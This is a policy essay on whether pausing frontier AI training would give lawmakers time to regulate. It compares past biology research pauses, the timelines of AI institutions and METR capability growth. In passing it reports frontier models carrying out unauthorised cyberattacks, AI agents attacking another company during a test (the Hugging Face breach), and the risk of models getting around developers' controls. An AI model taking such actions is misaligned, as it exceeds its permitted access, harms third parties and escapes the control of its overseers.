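While training continues, a delay in regulation usually saves a developer money. Suppose that strict rules would cost a company $3 billion a year. Each week without any rules would save it about $58 million, so it could afford to keep asking for more studies.

If a pause costs an AI company $200 million a week in delayed business, the company has a strong reason to want the rules finished. It will still prefer weak rules if they would save it $10 billion over five years compared with strict ones, which equals the cost of 50 weeks of pause. The company would accept strict rules now rather than wait more than 50 extra weeks for weak ones. But it would push hard for weak rules if they could be ready at the same time as strict ones or sooner.

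Lawmakers can write a strict draft before the pause begins and have it take effect automatically if nobody agrees on a better one. Developers would then have to show why a change is needed.

Some developers would want the pause to end sooner than others. The developer with the best model on sale might keep its lead longer during a pause, and might even prefer complicated rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. A company about to overtake it would want training to restart as soon as possible. Officials should therefore question developers separately and not let the leading company speak for the rest.

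A small real case began in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The company disabled both for all customers the next day. Five days later, according to the Miami Herald, the company and the White House had begun to draft a joint framework for assessing AI security risks. Losing its best products probably made Anthropic eager to negotiate. But other developers were not in the same position, and a private agreement with one company is a poor way to write rules for all of them.

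### Writing the rules during a pause: an illustration

No law or bill contains the following procedure. It assumes that Congress has paused training above 10²⁶ FLOP at five developers, passed strict default rules, and given a national authority the power to improve them. The number of days is an example.

| Days | What developers disclose or do | What the authority does | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
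| 1–30 | Hand over training plans, failed tests and two years of incident records. An executive swears that staff searched the listed records. | Stores secrets at a secure site and publishes a summary | Evaluators compare the records with what they see inside the companies |
| 31–75 | Answer written questions separately | Drafts the rules and publishes the answers with secrets removed | Academics, unions, state officials and security experts advise on the draft |
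| 76–120 | Comment publicly and give evidence for any change they want | Publishes every comment and a summary of every meeting | Anyone can comment, and affected groups receive money to hire experts |
| 121–150 | Try to follow the draft with models they already have | Checks which duties work in practice | Evaluators repeat the tests and report to the authority |
| 151–180 | Prepare to comply, but have no vote | Decides on the final rules and explains each change | Courts can review the decision |

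Suppose the draft requires developers to report within 72 hours whenever a model enters somebody else's system. Company A says it needs 15 days after confirming an intrusion, because its staff have to search millions of records. Company B replies that it searches its network records every week and can report within three days of each search.

The authority asks an evaluator to try B's method on A's records. The method works, but A will need two more employees to use it. The authority therefore requires a weekly search and a report within 72 hours of the day the search is due. It publishes A's request, B's evidence and the evaluator's result. If officials had consulted only A, they might have believed that no company could do better than 15 days.

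The trial might show that another rule is impossible to follow because it requires a test nobody knows how to run. The authority would then replace that rule with one evaluators can carry out, such as keeping the model off outside networks until a test exists. If officials had not agreed on a replacement by day 180, the default rules would take effect. Developers could keep asking for changes, but their requests would not delay the rules.

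## Whether a pause gives institutions enough time

The 180-day procedure sketched above relies on default rules and an authority that Congress has already created. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the more ambitious claim that a pause would help governments create such institutions. The best available test of that claim is how long comparable institutions have taken to set up. Two scientific pauses led to new rules, in 23 and 38 months, but both applied mainly to publicly funded research, and neither led Congress to set up a regulator.

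### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

By 1973, biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another, and several groups planned to put genes from animals and viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. They acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

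The letter also asked for two steps during the pause: an international meeting early in 1975, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines. Both requests succeeded. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could go ahead behind physical and biological barriers. The voluntary stop had lasted seven months, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed it.

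The official rules came 16 months after Asilomar. The committee debated three versions before NIH (1976) issued guidelines on 23 June that were stricter than the terms agreed there. Most research could continue in the meantime, so the pause itself produced only provisional terms.

The guidelines described four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms with airlocks, and three grades of safer bacteria. For the middle grade, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, which researchers could measure. Nobody has an equally good measure of how likely an AI model is to get around its developer's controls, so AI rules would be harder to write.

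NIH enforced its rules on recombinant DNA research through grants. At first the rules covered only research that NIH funded, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes, though other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to comply. An academic biologist who lost NIH money might have to close the laboratory, but a private company had much less to lose. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 to regulate the research by law, and none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH staff drafted the first and mildest bill, mainly to override local rules temporarily. Whether federal law should override local rules is also one of the main disputes over AI today. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines partly because he could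 revise them more easily than a law. NIH relaxed them in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no known harm.

Competition strained the rules even in this small, mostly academic field. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter. In early 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results after discovering the mistake. The start-up Genentech legally avoided the strictest requirements, which applied to natural DNA from humans and other higher organisms, by building an insulin gene artificially. An AI developer facing a compute threshold has a similar reason to look for methods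 the threshold doesn't count.

Investors and company revenue pay for most frontier AI, so no agency could stop it by withholding grants. A six-month wait also cost a biology department far less than it would cost a company with billions of dollars of chips. But inspectors have at least some chance of finding the thousands of specialised chips that frontier training needs, whereas a gene-splicing experiment fits on a laboratory bench.

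### The virus funding pause, 2014–2017

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or help them spread through the air between mammals. Biologists call this gain-of-function research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that officials also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The government again relied on its power as a funder, which gave it no control over privately funded laboratories.

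Like the pauses in Senator Bernie Sanders's bills, the 2014 federal pause on potentially risky pathogen research had an exit condition instead of an end date. It would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) said officials expected to finish in 2015. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months.

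The scientific advice took only half of the 38 months. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. The White House took eight more months to turn them into guidance for agencies, and the Department of Health and Human Services took another 11 to issue a framework that followed the guidance.

The framework told the department how to decide which of the riskiest projects to fund. It did not create an independent regulator or cover private laboratories. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy.

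This is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI pause to last until a regulator is ready. Officials had a narrow question, an existing department and control of the money, and they still overran by about two years. One likely reason is that they lost very little by the delay, and the scientists who wanted to restart had no good way to hurry them. AI companies would have far more money at stake and far more lobbyists, so they would probably get a faster decision than the virologists did, but it might be a worse one.

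### AI institutions built without a pause

Governments have created several AI institutions while companies continued to train AI models. The table shows the time from the first public proposal, or from the governor's signature for Illinois, to when the institution or law could begin its main work.

| Institution or law | Start | Able to act | Months | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | November 2023, when the institute opened | 6 | Tests with developers' agreement |
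| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give access | 10 | Tests with developers' agreement |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | Binding safety and reporting duties |
| California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | Binding safety and reporting duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | January 2028, when audits begin | At least 17 after signature | Compulsory outside audits |
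| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | Inspection of models, orders and fines |

The testing bodies took only months to set up because ministers and officials could create them inside existing departments without a new law. Once open, though, a testing body still needs time to produce results. The UK institute published its first results, on five models, in May 2024, about 13 months after the government announced the original taskforce.

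Binding law took nearly two years in the quickest complete cases. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was faster, but President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. Presidents can both issue and revoke executive orders without Congress.

The EU took 63 months partly because Parliament did not add duties for foundation models until June 2023. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began about 38 months after that vote. The last 24 of those months came after the Act had entered into force, because legislators wanted to give companies and officials time to prepare. Illinois similarly allows at least 17 months between signature and the first audits. A pause could shorten these preparation periods, because developers would have engineers free to work on complying with the new rules and legislators would have less reason to give them so long.

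A pause in training would have helped less in California. Legislators introduced and passed SB 1047 in under seven months, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. A pause would have given the two sides more time to negotiate, but they disagreed about how far the state should regulate AI.

Judging by this record, a government could open a testing body during a six-month pause, but it would probably not finish a binding law unless most of the drafting and bargaining was done beforehand.

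### What a pause would gain at AI's pace

The research group METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of

2^(m/4)

The length of the tasks a model can do would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in six months and 64 in two years. A model that starts with one-hour tasks could do tasks of eight working days by the end of the two years.

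The rate of AI progress is quite uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | Nearly 300-fold |
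| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 11-fold |

These differences barely matter over a six-month pause but become very large over the time it takes to pass a law. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length the best models reached in spring 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. A longer time horizon also doesn't translate directly into more danger, since a regulator may easily cope with a model that can do a week's worth of software work but struggle with one that can do a few hours' worth of dangerous biology.

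Still, the four-month rate gives a rough idea of how much a pause would help. Suppose a legislature takes 23 months to get from the first draft of a law to the first day of enforcement, as California did. Without a pause, the time horizon grows about 54-fold over that period. If all growth stops for six of those months, it grows about 19-fold. This makes the legislature's problem much easier, but it is still writing rules for models very different from the ones it knew at the start. To prevent any growth while the law is being made, the pause would have to last the whole 23 months.

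The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the pause. It assumes that growth would stop completely, but chips and training methods would keep improving, and developers could make up some of the lost ground afterwards. It also assumes that the legislature works equally fast with or without a pause. If the pause delayed the law by six months, the models would have 23 months to grow, the same as without a pause.

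### Racing a moving target

In March 2024, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, reviewed the first year after the letter in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). He welcomed Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and the declaration that 28 countries had signed at Britain's AI summit. He concluded that regulators had made progress "but the technology has advanced faster". He also thought companies would keep experimenting until their systems were plainly dangerous, so restraint would have to come from outside.

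The history of the EU Act supports him. Lawmakers began drafting it before ChatGPT existed and had to add rules for the most important kind of model halfway through. AP wrote in December 2026 that people had known AI two years earlier mainly for research help and generated images, but that frontier models now solve complex problems independently and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A law that came into force that month would have been introduced as a bill in January 2025 if it had moved at California's speed.

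Another way to deal with changing technology is to let the regulator change the rules. NIH did this when it relaxed its guidelines after two and a half years, and it could just as easily have tightened them. A regulator with that power needs less time at the start because its first rules don't have to get everything right. But the regulator still has to be set up first, and the power to amend rules is not much use if each amendment takes a year.

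At the start of December 2026, a new American group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign with a seven-figure budget to halt all frontier AI development. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it enough time to write good legislation. In AP's report, he did not say how long the pause should last. Congress considered regulating recombinant DNA for more than three years without agreeing on a law, so a pause that gives it enough time might have to be very long.

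Irreplaceable modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* describes how Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Just over two years later, about a million people marched in New York in support. Roughly a third of American voters could vote on freeze proposals, which passed almost everywhere, but neither government adopted the freeze. The House of Representatives approved a resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate one class of missiles. The movement is a good precedent for changing public opinion but a poor one for getting a halt quickly. Aroneanu needs a halt before he can give Congress any time.

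Some researchers want a pause lasting years. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of one group propose that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. That would be long enough for every institution in the table above. But governments would first have to agree on international control of chip production, which would be a larger institution than any in the table.

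Many employees of frontier AI companies want governments to prepare for a pause before deciding on one. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which says society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Preparing first avoids starting a pause that nobody can check, but AI keeps advancing while governments build the tools, and they may not finish in time.

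### Whether a pause would remove the urgency

Legislators often act because something has gone wrong. If a pause prevented new systems and new accidents, members of Congress might turn to problems that seem more urgent, and the companies' lobbyists would have a calmer period to weaken the rules. The virus pause fits this argument, since officials missed their target by about two years after the risky work stopped.

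Recombinant DNA research is a partial counterexample. Nobody had been hurt, yet scientists and the NIH produced detailed rules in under two years. The scientists were worried, wanted to get back to work, and respected the committee that wrote the rules. Congress, which had none of these reasons to act, failed to pass a law.

An AI pause would probably sustain more urgency than the virus pause did, because existing products would stay in use and keep causing harm, and developers would lose money every week. Waiting for accidents is also a bad plan if the first serious one could kill thousands of people.

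A better objection is that governments learn what to regulate from real systems. If Congress had paused training in April 2023 and adopted FLI's brief, it would have required certification before deployment, which comes too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers in 2023 had little reason to think about hundreds of AI agents attacking another company during a test. Careful experts might have foreseen it, but they would have had trouble persuading a majority. A pause that began after such an incident would give legislators a concrete problem and time to solve it, which is an argument for pausing later than FLI wanted. But the incident that persuades them could be much worse than the Hugging Face breach.

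The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against spending time on an agreement by citing the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which began with five recognised nuclear powers and did not stop four more countries from getting the bomb. The article credits most of the treaty's apparent success to American protection of allies, which is plausible for Japan and South Korea. But President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Half a century after that date there were nine, which is at least consistent with the treaty having helped.

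### Congress after the incidents and the elections

Lawmakers quickly introduced bills after the incidents of 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act came within two days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee four months later. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. Even then, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules, so they would not be due until about March 2027.

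Events also changed what lawmakers wanted to include in bills. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The rewrite delayed the bill but also improved it. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

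The November elections strengthened the case for legislation. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" and was more optimistic than a year earlier.

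Public concern doesn't determine which rules legislators should write. AP reported that in early December, members still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones and whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. President Trump objects to anything that might hinder the industry. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers matters such as child protection and electricity prices. He added that it may be hard to do this and also convince voters that the legislation deals with all their concerns.

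By 4 December, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models, report incidents or accept outside audits. It had passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The AI measure closest to passage was a set of chip export controls that members were trying to add to the annual defence bill. A security scandal at Nvidia had given the effort new momentum, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. The controls would affect who can buy advanced chips, but would not stop American developers from training models as before.

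State governments may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. A state bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect around December 2028 if it moved as fast as California's.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. He called that delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

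No government in the table created even a testing body in 90 days. But 90 days could be enough for an existing body to examine one model and object before the developer used it to build the next. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows only about 1.7-fold in that time, so the model under examination would still be close to the frontier. The waiting period would be only a delay unless Congress gave a testing body the staff to run the tests and the power to extend the wait when a model failed them.
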